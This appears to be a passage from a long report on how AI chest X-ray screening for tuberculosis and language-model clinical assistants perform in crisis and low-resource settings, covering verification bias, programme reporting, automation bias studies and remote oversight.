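John and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some people with tuberculosis. They expect the number to be small because, among people who scored below 0.5, fewer than 3% of those tested were positive. But 4,528 people scored under 0.3, so if 1% of them had tuberculosis, that would be 45 cases, more than half as many as the study found.

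The reweighting method doesn't work for the Gaza study because it needs at least a few verified people in every group, and none of the study's low scorers were verified.

### How the Uganda study dealt with low scorers

Sung and colleagues could not test everyone they screened around Kampala, but they tested people with much lower X-ray scores than most programmes do. They offered X-rays to anyone aged 15 or over who was not already on tuberculosis treatment. Teams set up tents near health facilities, markets and transport hubs, and invited companions, staff and passers-by as well as patients. The researchers started with the threshold that qXR's maker recommends, 0.5, then lowered it to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later, because they had spare tests and wanted to learn about people with low scores. They based their accuracy estimates mainly on the 45,758 people screened after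 the last change.

This showed that cases still occur well below the recommended threshold. Among 2,166 people who scored between 0.1 and 0.2 and had a valid Xpert result, 17 (0.8%) were positive. A programme that followed the manufacturer's advice would have cleared all 17.

Even so, 43,886 of the 52,835 people screened (83%) scored under 0.1 and had no sputum test. The researchers assumed that 0.1% of them would have tested positive, based on another Ugandan study in which everyone had an Xpert test. They also tried values from 0.05% to 0.3%, which is the estimated share of Uganda's whole population with Xpert-positive tuberculosis.

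| Assumed share positive among scores under 0.1 | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Sensitivity at 0.1 | Specificity at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79.1% | 89.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.3% | 65.6% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

A difference of two cases per thousand people lowers the sensitivity by about 14 or 15 percentage points because the group is so large. Among 43,886 people, 0.1% is 44 people and 0.3% is 132, a large difference when the study found only 382 cases in all. Specificity barely changes, because a hundred more or fewer cases make little difference among tens of thousands of healthy people. A programme that tests few low scorers can therefore still estimate specificity fairly well, as long as tuberculosis is rare, but its sensitivity remains uncertain.

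Uganda is a stable country, and the researchers expect the share of ill people among low scorers to vary with how common tuberculosis is locally. A team working in a camp with twice as much tuberculosis therefore can't simply use the 0.1% from Uganda. It can still report sensitivity under several assumptions, as the Uganda researchers did, so that readers can see how much the result depends on each.

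Bounds can also come from the data alone. In the Gaza study, sensitivity would be 100% if no low scorer was ill and 7% if all of them were. The lower figure is implausible, but the wide range shows that the study has no information about missed cases. Narrowing it requires outside knowledge, such as a national survey.

Several reasonable methods can give quite different answers from the same data. Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases*, reanalysed the rural South African survey, in which about half of 9,869 people had both an Xpert test and a culture. They assessed CAD4TB version 7 at a threshold of 18.28, chosen to give at least 90% sensitivity against those tests.

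| How the analysis treats untested people | Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 90.1% | 54.6% | 1.4% |
| Counts them all as healthy | 89.9% | 64.7% | 0.7% |
| Predicts results only for those who should have had a test | 86.0% | 64.8% | 0.9% |
| Predicts results for all of them | 72.1% | 64.8% | 1.1% |

Abuzerr and Zinszer counted most of their untested people as healthy. Doing so corrects the specificity but leaves the sensitivity as high as before, because it adds no missed cases. Predicting everyone's result from characteristics such as age, symptoms and score lowers the sensitivity by 18 points.

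Keter and colleagues prefer a more elaborate model that treats Xpert and culture as imperfect too. It estimated sensitivity at about 89%, but under one of their two main assumptions the margin of error ran from 55% to 98%. In their simulations, counting untested people as healthy barely biased the prevalence estimate if under 3% of the population was ill. But the simulations assumed that only 0.1% of people with no symptoms, a normal X-ray and a low score had tuberculosis. Both conditions could fail in a crowded camp. Chen and colleagues report that estimated prevalence in a Lesotho survey ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on the method.

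### When the confirmatory test misses the disease

Testing low scorers would still undercount missed cases, because a single Xpert test on one sample misses many of them. The best evidence comes from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* (Macpherson, Kik and colleagues, 2024), a study of 483 adults in Khayelitsha, South Africa, who lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. Researchers tried to collect three sputum samples from each person, whether or not they felt ill. For most of the samples, participants inhaled a salty mist to make them cough.

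They found 23 people with tuberculosis. The routine approach, one Xpert test on sputum that a person coughs up unaided, would have found seven. Only 60% of participants could produce sputum without help, compared with 96% after the mist. The researchers then followed the participants for a median of 4.6 years, and 38 more developed tuberculosis. Among people whom the software flagged but whose routine test was negative, more than 30% either had tuberculosis detected in the extra samples or developed it later.

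Some of the software's "false positives" are therefore true cases that the laboratory missed, and the 19 negative results in Gaza may include a few. The Khayelitsha figures are based on only 23 cases and apply to household contacts, who are at very high risk. A programme in north-east Nigeria or elsewhere can retest people with very high scores without doing a study first. According to the review *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis*, one mobile screening programme in Nigeria found 11 more cases by following up people who had a negative first Xpert but scored 80 or more on CAD4TB.

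The long follow-up depended on a working health system. Only 64% of the participants came back for a second round of sputum tests, but the province's electronic records of laboratory results and prescriptions gave the researchers an outcome for 97%. Those records supplied 21 of the 38 later cases. People who flee across a border leave such records behind, if they had any.

### What programmes report after a positive result

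Screening programmes in crisis settings mostly report how many people they X-rayed and how many cases they found. The table compares four such programmes. The Ethiopian figures are from *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Screening for TB Case Finding* (2026) by Management Sciences for Health (MSH), an aid organisation that runs a tuberculosis project there.

| Programme | X-rayed | Flagged | Flagged and tested | Confirmed | Diagnosed or treated |
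|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North-east Nigeria, 2022 | 5,297 | 769 | 738 | 85 | 85 |
| Ethiopia, displaced people, 2025–26 | 593 | 401 | 107 | 11 | 30 |
| Kakuma refugee camp, Kenya, 2022–25 | 12,448 | Not given | Not given | 539 | 660 |
| Batangafo hospital, 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 203 |

In north-east Nigeria, 96% of the people who scored 0.3 or more gave sputum, so the positive predictive values of 11% at that threshold and about 18% at 0.5 are reliable. Staff took samples to the nearest Xpert laboratory in a cold box, collected the results the next day, and linked all 85 patients to treatment. That is an achievement in a region where one of the two states had five working public X-ray machines and two public-sector radiologists for more than 4.5 million people. But John and colleagues do not report how many patients finished six months of treatment, which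 may be especially hard for nomadic families.

The study by John and colleagues is weaker evidence that the software beats questions about symptoms. A cough of two weeks or more identified only 40% of the cases and any symptom identified 90.6%, while a software score threshold of 0.5 identified 89.4% with fewer than half as many tests as asking about any symptom. However, most people with symptoms and low scores gave no sputum. Symptom questions would have caught any cases among them that the software would have missed, so leaving these people out favours the software.

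Ethiopia's programme covered several groups in four regions between January 2025 and March 2026. Almost all the prisoners, health workers, people with HIV and household contacts it flagged had an Xpert test. Only 27% of the flagged displaced people, who came from five sites, were tested, which left 294 with suspicious results and no test. About 10% of the displaced people tested were positive. If the same share of the other 294 were ill, the programme missed about 30 confirmable cases, nearly three times as many as it confirmed in that group. Nobody knows whether the untested were more or less likely to be ill than the tested, and the report doesn't give a reason for the gap in testing.

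The AI flagged 68% of displaced people, compared with 26% of people in the general community and 7% in prisons, which is also a warning sign. If the 30 diagnosed people were the only ones ill, specificity at the sites for displaced people was about 34%. Poor image quality, an unsuitable threshold, smoke-damaged lungs or a decision to X-ray mainly people who were already coughing could each explain the high rate. Testing a few dozen people at random and having some of the images read a second time would help to distinguish between these explanations.

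MSH also counts many people whom doctors diagnosed without laboratory confirmation. They made up 748 (45%) of the 1,660 cases in the whole programme and 19 of the 30 among displaced people. Doctors often have good reason to treat without confirmation, as the Khayelitsha results suggest, but a diagnosis based on the same X-ray that the software flagged is not an independent check on the software. In an earlier pilot at ten Ethiopian hospitals, 205 people without symptoms had an abnormal X-ray, and doctors diagnosed 194 (95%) of them with tuberculosis, with 82% of those diagnoses lacking laboratory confirmation. The 95% therefore mostly measures how often doctors agreed with the X-ray, and can't be read as a positive predictive value.

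MSH argues that without AI, 912 infectious people with no symptoms could have gone undetected. But 912 is the number of laboratory-confirmed cases in the whole programme, and the community teams also screened for symptoms, so some of these people probably had a cough that a health worker would have asked about.

Wrongly clearing people can cause harm in Ethiopia too, because the programme offers preventive treatment to some people with a clear result. It started 1,275 people on this treatment, including 38 displaced people. Preventive treatment uses fewer drugs than a full course, so anyone whose active tuberculosis the software missed would get too little treatment, and the bacteria might become resistant.

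The figures from the Kakuma refugee camp are far larger but less detailed. According to *New Frontiers in TB Control*, the Kenya Red Cross took 12,448 X-rays between September 2022 and September 2025, about half of them on outreach visits. Xpert confirmed 539 cases, a screening yield of 4.3% if each X-ray was of a different person, and 660 people started treatment. At least 121 of the people treated (18%) therefore had no laboratory confirmation, and more if some of the 539 never started treatment.

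Some of those 121 may have had tuberculosis that Xpert missed, or disease outside the lungs. Others may have been healthy people with scarred lungs who took months of unnecessary antibiotics. Readers can't tell these groups apart from the published summary, because it doesn't give the number of people the software flagged, the number who had an Xpert test, or any treatment outcomes. Without the first two numbers, they can't calculate the positive predictive value either.

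The yield shows that screening people with symptoms and household contacts in the camp finds many cases, but it doesn't show that the software found them, since symptoms alone would have sent many of the same people for a test. The Red Cross reports shorter delays than with its earlier symptom-based screening but gives no figures for either method. It also reports that the system can read up to 1,200 images a day. At that speed it would have read three years of X-rays in under 11 days, so reading speed did not limit the programme.

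At Batangafo, the software helped to find 90 of 203 cases, but its sensitivity can't be calculated as 44% because MSF doesn't explain how doctors found the other 113. Some may have been children, whom the software doesn't cover, or people with disease outside the lungs. Others may never have had an X-ray. But if any were X-rayed and scored 40 or below, the software missed cases that the doctor caught.

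The hospital could count them from its own records by listing the 203 patients with their ages, scores and test results. This would cost almost nothing and would give the first estimate of missed cases from a hospital in a crisis setting. The estimate would be incomplete, because the list would leave out patients with low scores whom the doctor also sent home. A count of diagnoses in the years before 2024 would help show whether the software led to any additional diagnoses.

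Iraq, which is recovering from war and still has more than a million displaced people, reports the most striking improvement. Arab News' *How falling cases of tuberculosis in Iraq reflect a wider health system* (2025) gives figures from the International Organization for Migration, whose mobile teams screen camps, prisons and remote settlements. Between 2019 and 2024, the detection rate rose from 4% to 14% for ordinary tuberculosis and from 2% to 19% for drug-resistant tuberculosis. The article doesn't explain what these are percentages of. They could be shares of the estimated cases in the country or of the people screened, which would mean very different things.

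The increases can't be credited to the software, because the same effort that brought the ten CAD4TB units also brought new GeneXpert machines in four provinces, seven mobile teams and a computer system for sharing laboratory results. The larger rise, in drug-resistant disease, points towards the laboratories, since molecular tests can detect drug resistance and X-rays can't. The X-ray units probably helped by reaching people who would otherwise have had no test, such as prisoners whom guards could not easily bring to a clinic. Comparing provinces that received the X-ray units and the Xpert machines at different times could separate the two effects, if the dates are on record.

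Reported cases in Iraq also fell from 45 to 23 per 100,000 people over the decade to 2023. Better screening normally raises reported cases at first, so the fall more likely reflects less disease, better treatment or some years of weak detection than an effect of the software.

None of these five programmes reports how many of the people it found were cured, died or stopped treatment. For Iraq, a Global Fund adviser quotes a success rate of 75% to 80% for the newer treatment of drug-resistant tuberculosis, compared with 50% for the old one, but these figures don't refer to patients found by software. The Batangafo programme already repeats the sputum test after two months of treatment. If MSF published those results separately for the 90 patients the software helped find and the other 113, readers could at least see whether both groups were still in care and getting better.

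## Who catches the software's mistakes when clinicians are scarce?

When clinicians are scarce, often nobody catches the software's mistakes. WHO recommends tuberculosis software on the assumption that a laboratory will confirm the disease and a clinician will decide on treatment. Both safeguards need staff, supplies and electricity, which crisis settings lack. Even a clinician who is present may miss the mistakes. In experiments, doctors often accepted wrong answers from software, especially when they had little experience, though nearly all of these experiments took place in stable countries.

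### What each safeguard catches

Xpert testing catches the software's false alarms, because a healthy person whom the software flags will usually test negative. It misses ill people whom the software clears, because they aren't sent for testing. Only a person who looks again can find them, as when a doctor in Batangafo orders a test for a patient who seems ill despite a low score.

| What is missing | Healthy people whom the software flags | Ill people whom the software clears |
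|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Xpert rules out most of them | A clinician may notice symptoms and order a test |
| Xpert | A clinician has to decide without proof | A clinician can only treat on suspicion |
| The clinician | Xpert rules out most of them | Nobody looks again |
| Both | They get treatment they don't need, or go home | Nobody looks again |

Xpert needs steady power and a new cartridge for every sample, and an outage mid-run can waste the cartridge. The screening equipment can be hardier than the laboratory. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* describes a Nigerian programme that uses a completely wireless X-ray unit and qXR in areas without electricity. A team with this equipment could go on producing scores for weeks after the nearest laboratory had stopped testing. A programme can raise its score threshold to send fewer people for testing when the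 laboratory is overloaded, but this doesn't help once the cartridges have run out.

Clinicians may be absent because a programme planned to work without them. *User perspectives on the use of X-rays and computer-aided detection for TB* (Barrett, Creswell and colleagues, 2022) recommends CAD particularly for conflict settings because it allows task shifting, which means giving a specialist's work to less specialised staff. That is a good reason to buy the software, but it also removes the person who would have noticed its errors.

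### How a score becomes a diagnosis

In the earlier example of 10,000 people screened at 5% prevalence, the software flags 3,300 people, of whom 450 have tuberculosis. If the cartridges run out, the programme could treat all 3,300, including 2,850 who don't have the disease. It could treat none of them and leave the 450 without drugs. It could also have a clinician decide whom to treat. A clinician who correctly judged 70% of the people with tuberculosis and 70% of those without it would treat 315 people who have the disease and 855 who don't, and would send 135 people with tuberculosis home.

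Treating only the highest scorers in the Ugandan study would still have meant treating many people without tuberculosis. Fewer than a quarter of those who scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on qXR had a positive Xpert test. Xpert misses some cases, so the true share with tuberculosis was probably higher.

Doctors may treat tuberculosis without laboratory proof, and sometimes should, for example when a patient is very ill and can't cough up sputum. The practice is also common where laboratories exist. *Clinical Decision-Making and Factors in the Diagnosis and Management*, a study of health workers in the Philippines, reports that it remains common there despite national and WHO guidelines that emphasise laboratory confirmation. The software can influence such a diagnosis because the doctor has already seen its score. *Early user perspectives* warns that high scores without laboratory confirmation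 can lead to overdiagnosis when clinicians rely on them too much, and to underdiagnosis when they distrust the software.

A person wrongly flagged for tuberculosis faces six months of drugs that can damage the liver, and the real cause of the abnormal X-ray, such as pneumonia, heart failure or cancer, may go untreated. The diagnosis can also do social harm. Residents of Tondo told interviewers that people avoid those who have tuberculosis, and some had come to be screened because they needed a report clearing them for work.

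Unnecessary treatment can also use up drugs that other people need. If the programme in the example had enough drugs for 500 people and treated flagged people in the order they arrived, about 68 of those treated would have tuberculosis and 432 would not.

These mistakes are hard to discover afterwards. Rifampicin, one of the four drugs in the first phase of tuberculosis treatment, also kills many other bacteria, so a patient with pneumonia may improve on it. Other chest infections clear up without drugs. In either case, the patient's recovery seems to confirm the software's diagnosis, and the programme records a successfully treated case.

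### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation and describes the clearest experiment in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

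*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans. On some scans, real software had marked aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) that weren't there. The table shows how often readers answered correctly in each experiment.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms, correct suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no software | Brain scans, false mark |
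|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

(For the brain scans, the right answer means rating the scan as entirely unremarkable.)

Experience protected readers completely in one experiment and partly in the other. The aneurysm study had only 30 readings per group, and the mammography study used a simulated product with an unusually high error rate, so neither predicts how often a clinic would make such mistakes. But even the least experienced readers, who were misled most in both studies, were doctors who worked with such images, whereas many of the people who oversee CAD in a camp have never learned to read an X-ray.

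Warning clinicians that the software is unreliable may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

Software can also raise a novice's overall accuracy while making the novice worse at finding disease. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students read images before and after seeing AI feedback, which included a heatmap, a coloured overlay like the one CAD4TB produces. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose by 4.4 points, but their accuracy on images that showed disease fell by 3.4 points. A programme that measured only overall accuracy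 would have missed that decline.

### Why a non-specialist can't simply overrule the software

It may be sensible for an inexperienced health worker to defer to the software. Suppose the software reads 80% of X-rays correctly, the health worker reads 60% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 44% of the X-rays, and the software will be right in 73% of those disagreements. If the health worker always overruled the software, the programme's accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%.

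But a health worker who always defers to the software adds no protection, so the programme is only as accurate as the software, even if the protocol gives a human the final decision. This is a particular problem when an organisation bought the software because no specialist was available. The health worker can't judge the image better than the software can, and can't tell which disagreements are the 27% in which the software is wrong.

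The overseer can still catch mistakes that don't require reading the X-ray. A nurse can find out that the patient is eight, has had tuberculosis before or has a bandaged chest, none of which goes into the score. She can also ask about a cough. A protocol that lists such cases and tells her what to do in each would probably be more useful than a general instruction to use her judgement, though this is an inference from these experiments, none of which tested it.

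### What trained doctors do with wrong advice

The most relevant recent experiment took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025, outside a crisis setting. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors, who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the model's unaltered suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

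Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free suggestions | Suggestions with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

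Only half of the second group's cases contained errors. If the doctors did as well as the first group on the other half, the errors lowered their scores by about 28 points on each affected case. The doctors had also received twenty hours of training, more than most crisis programmes could offer, and were free to ignore the suggestions.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Its cases were fictitious, and its AI advice was wrong half the time, which is far worse than what a good model gives. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models that make fewer mistakes, but doctors may become less alert to errors they seldom see.

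A wrong answer is more persuasive when evidence appears to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries an assistant that answers questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. It ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model that newer models have also surpassed. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

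The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 cases, the doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong. Among these, doctors who thought no citation supported the wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Those who thought a citation did support it kept their own in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some doctors may have judged the citations supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

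A heatmap may have a similar effect in CAD. The same software produces both the score and the red patch over the lung that seems to support it, so a mistaken score can come with a convincing picture.

Not every study finds that doctors follow the software's advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics in which a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments. It is weaker evidence that they would have caught its errors, because the trial did not deliberately give them wrong advice.

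### What staff in Tondo did when they disagreed

The best account of such disagreements in a CAD programme comes from MSF's screening project in Tondo, a poor district in a stable country. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (Phillips, Galvan and colleagues, 2026) draws on 31 interviews, three group discussions and four hour-long observations between January and April 2023, starting about three months after the software arrived. The participants were eight MSF managers and staff, seven local doctors and health officials, 16 people who had been screened, and 19 community leaders.

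The software changed who decided whom to refer. Before it arrived, radiologists read every X-ray and made that decision. Afterwards, they read only those that scored above the threshold, and people with a low score and no symptoms went straight to the exit. Staff liked the change because the queue for the radiologist shrank and the software took over much of the data entry.

But the radiologists could now catch only the software's false alarms, because they never saw the X-rays of people without symptoms whom it had cleared. Many CAD programmes save specialists' time in this way, so they no longer check the X-rays of people the software may have missed.

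Staff still felt responsible for the patients after the software took over their decision. The radiologists' overall referral rate had been similar to the software's, but the two disagreed about individual people. Some staff wanted to be able to override the score and order a test for someone below the threshold, though one of them conceded that this would use up resources, "so maybe not".

Others went along with the software in their reports. When an X-ray scored above the threshold but looked normal to the radiologist, the radiologist still had to report specific findings. One described ticking the kind of lesion the software had indicated, despite disagreeing.

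This matters for validation as well as for the patient. A researcher who later used those reports as the reference standard would count the software's false alarm as a correct reading, backed by a radiologist's signature. A form with a box for "software flagged, reader sees nothing" would prevent this at almost no cost and give the programme a running count of disagreements.

Some staff described the software as a second opinion and examined the patient more thoroughly when its score did not match their own reading. Over time they learned where it tended to go wrong. Older people and those with earlier lung disease often scored in the 40s and 50s without having tuberculosis. Nipple shadows and the soft tissue of the neck could cause errors, and an X-ray taken before the patient had breathed in fully tended to produce a false positive. Staff noticed that the software missed the swollen lymph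 nodes typical of children with the disease. Regular reviews of how many people tested positive at each score helped them decide when to trust the software.

They could learn this because the project had radiologists, a tuberculosis doctor and prompt Xpert results, all of which a camp may lack. Even there, the outputs confused people. Two X-rays with scores of 94 and 95 could have very different heatmaps, and trainers had to stress that the score, not the heatmap, should decide the referral. MSF staff told Phillips and colleagues that the software was for screening, not diagnosis. Yet one staff member also called it very good assistance in deciding whether to treat a patient, which shows how easily screening software can end up guiding treatment.

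Patients can also catch mistakes by coming back if they still feel ill. Some of those interviewed in Tondo might have trusted the software too much to do that. One man said that a computer "doesn't make mistakes", and another believed it could detect all his diseases. But a woman with a negative X-ray and a positive sputum test was puzzled that the results did not match. Telling people that a low score doesn't rule out tuberculosis, and that they should return if they keep coughing, is an inexpensive way to find some missed cases.

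MSF's research centre led the study of MSF's own project, and only eight of its staff took part, so other projects may have different problems.

### Programmes that run without medical staff

*Early user perspectives*, a 2023 article, collects the field experience of people who had run or supported CAD programmes in countries such as Nigeria, Zambia, Peru, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Vietnam. It did not measure how often errors occurred. Several programmes did not use medical staff to recruit people, take the X-rays or collect sputum. Because a threshold turns the CAD score into a yes or no, project staff and even lay workers could decide who should give sputum. Vietnam and Bangladesh require a physician or radiographer to be available while the X-ray machine is in use. Elsewhere, according to the article, the arrangement depends on local rules and on how much risk the organisation will accept.

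A lay worker can apply a threshold as reliably as a radiologist, so this delegation is reasonable as long as an Xpert test follows. The risk begins when a clinician has to interpret the result. Some general practitioners found it hard to reconcile a high tuberculosis score with another condition visible on the X-ray, such as a collapsed lung. A patient with a collapsed lung may need urgent help, and a referral for a sputum test would delay it.

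Software also fails in ways unrelated to accuracy. Cloud-based products stop working when the internet goes down, and offline units can fall behind if X-rays arrive too quickly. The article reports that such downtime can cause major delays where no human reader is on site to take over.

The same article describes the opposite arrangement, in which the software catches people's mistakes. One programme ran CAD in the background at nine Mumbai hospitals where tuberculosis was not the doctors' main concern, and recorded a rise in yield from 18% to 27%. The figure comes from a personal communication and has no comparison group. Still, in this arrangement a doctor reads every X-ray, and the software only adds cases to the doctor's list.

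Responsibility for errors is also often unclear. *Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings* (Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues, 2026), by a team in Sana'a, Yemen, reviews 44 studies from low- and middle-income countries, though the studies are mostly not about war. It describes a shortage of people who can manage and validate AI tools, and a lack of clear policies on what happens when a tool makes an error. Without such a policy, the health worker who followed the tool's score is most likely to be blamed.

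### When the software declines to answer

An early warning came from Thailand, a stable country with a working referral system. Google researchers had built software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. It had matched specialists in tests on stored images. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied its use in 11 Thai clinics where nurses took the photographs. In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) for falling below its quality standard.

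Many clinics had no room they could darken, so the photographs came out too dim or blurred. The protocol sent patients with rejected images to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a lost day's work. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected images they thought were good enough to read. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, but only if someone else can examine the patient. CAD4TB gave no valid score for 7% of the migrants in Gelaw and colleagues' study, and a hospital with no one to read the X-rays must decide what to do with them. It could repeat the X-ray or send them all for Xpert, as if the software had flagged them. Sending them home would treat a missing score as a negative result.

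### Language-model assistants in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions after they make them. It runs inside the electronic medical record. When a clinician enters a diagnosis or treatment, a language model reviews the notes and returns a green signal if no action is needed, yellow if there is advice to consider, or red if a problem requires review. The clinician can still disregard the signal.

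The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not differ significantly between the groups. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2026), a conference abstract on the work, reports that the researchers assigned clinicians to the two groups at random. It lists OpenAI, which makes the model, among the institutions involved.

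A more independent trial followed, funded by the Gates Foundation, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics were randomised, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The trial ran from April to July 2025 and used GPT-4o, the same superseded model as in the Pakistani experiment. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

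| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups of clinicians had seen very different numbers of patients at each clinic. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. That interval includes the possibility of no effect and corresponds to a range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. Detecting modest differences in deaths or admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

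The documented quality of care did improve. Reviewers of 2,000 consultations were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the notes may be better partly because the model prompts clinicians to write more.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decision was unjustified in 716 cases, so they must have set aside some or all of the advice in at least 521 of these.

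In these clinics, therefore, clinicians ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The order of events may partly explain this. A clinician who has already written down a diagnosis has a view to defend, whereas the readers in the mammography experiment saw the suggestion along with the image. Agweyu and colleagues cite *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, which drew on 42 Penda staff, as evidence that clinical officers saw the tool as an aid that left their autonomy intact.

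The review of red alerts tested only the advice the model gave. It could not count the dangerous mistakes for which the signal stayed green, the equivalent of low scorers in a tuberculosis programme.

The trial is good evidence that a tool like this can run in a busy clinic without obvious harm, for about four US cents per patient. It is weaker evidence for crisis settings, because Penda's clinics are private and urban, with electronic records, regular audits and peer review, and the trial excluded patients who needed emergency care. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards might benefit more, which is plausible, but advice to order a test or prescribe a drug has little value where the test or drug is unavailable.

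### The Rhazes pilot in Lebanon

Few language-model assistants have reached hospitals in crisis settings. In 2025 the company Rhazes AI began piloting one in the outpatient and emergency departments of Al Hamshari Hospital in southern Lebanon. The Palestine Red Crescent Society runs the hospital, which serves Palestinian refugees who have no access to the national health service. It has 80 beds and 56 doctors for more than 4,000 patients a month.

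According to Tech.eu, the assistant transcribes the consultation and drafts notes and admission documents. It also suggests diagnoses, tests, referrals and a treatment plan that accounts for details such as a penicillin allergy. Doctors can use it on their phones, which matters because some of the hospitals the company works with have only one or two computers for the entire staff.

A doctor who was in the room can spot errors in the notes of a conversation, but errors in treatment advice are harder to spot, particularly at Al Hamshari, where doctors have to work outside their own speciality because there is nowhere to refer patients. The company's chief executive says the tool's main benefit is that it lets doctors safely expand their scope. But working outside their speciality also puts them in the same position as the non-specialist who oversees CAD. The doctors in Pakistan who followed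 wrong advice had 75 minutes for six tidy cases, while many doctors at Al Hamshari see 60 patients a day.

Rhazes AI funded the pilot and announced a non-randomised controlled trial for August to November 2025. The trial was to measure the time doctors spend on documentation, their confidence in their decisions, and patient flow. Time and patient flow are reasonable measures for a tool that mostly does paperwork.

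None of the three shows whether the advice is correct. Confidence could even be misleading, because persuasive wrong advice may raise it as well. The chief executive also said the hospitals lack the infrastructure to collect detailed data. A modest addition would be to have an independent doctor check a random sample of the assistant's treatment plans against the patients' notes and record how often the treating doctor had changed a plan that was wrong.

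## What does humanitarian telemedicine show about checking diagnoses remotely?

Remote specialists can review a diagnosis within hours, even when the patient is in a war zone, but they seldom learn whether they were right. When MSF's telemedicine service asked field staff how their patients had fared, it received answers for fewer than one in four. AI tools depend on the same staff for follow-up and will probably do no better. Remote specialists can still help validate software by providing diagnoses to compare with its output where there is no laboratory, and by regularly checking a sample of its results.

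### How the MSF service works

Most humanitarian telemedicine services use a "store-and-forward" system, in which a clinician uploads a case and a specialist replies later, so neither needs a live connection. *Seven years of telemedicine in Médecins Sans Frontières* (Delaigue, Bonnardot and colleagues, 2018) describes the system MSF has used since 2010. A field clinician, called the referrer, writes up the case and attaches photographs or scans. A coordinator, usually a practising doctor with MSF field experience, chooses a specialist from a network of volunteers and MSF advisers and follows the case until the referrer has a proper answer.

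Between July 2010 and June 2017, staff in 63 countries submitted 5,646 cases, many from places at war such as South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Yemen. The median number of clinical cases rose from two to 18 a week, while the median wait for a first reply fell from 20 hours to five.

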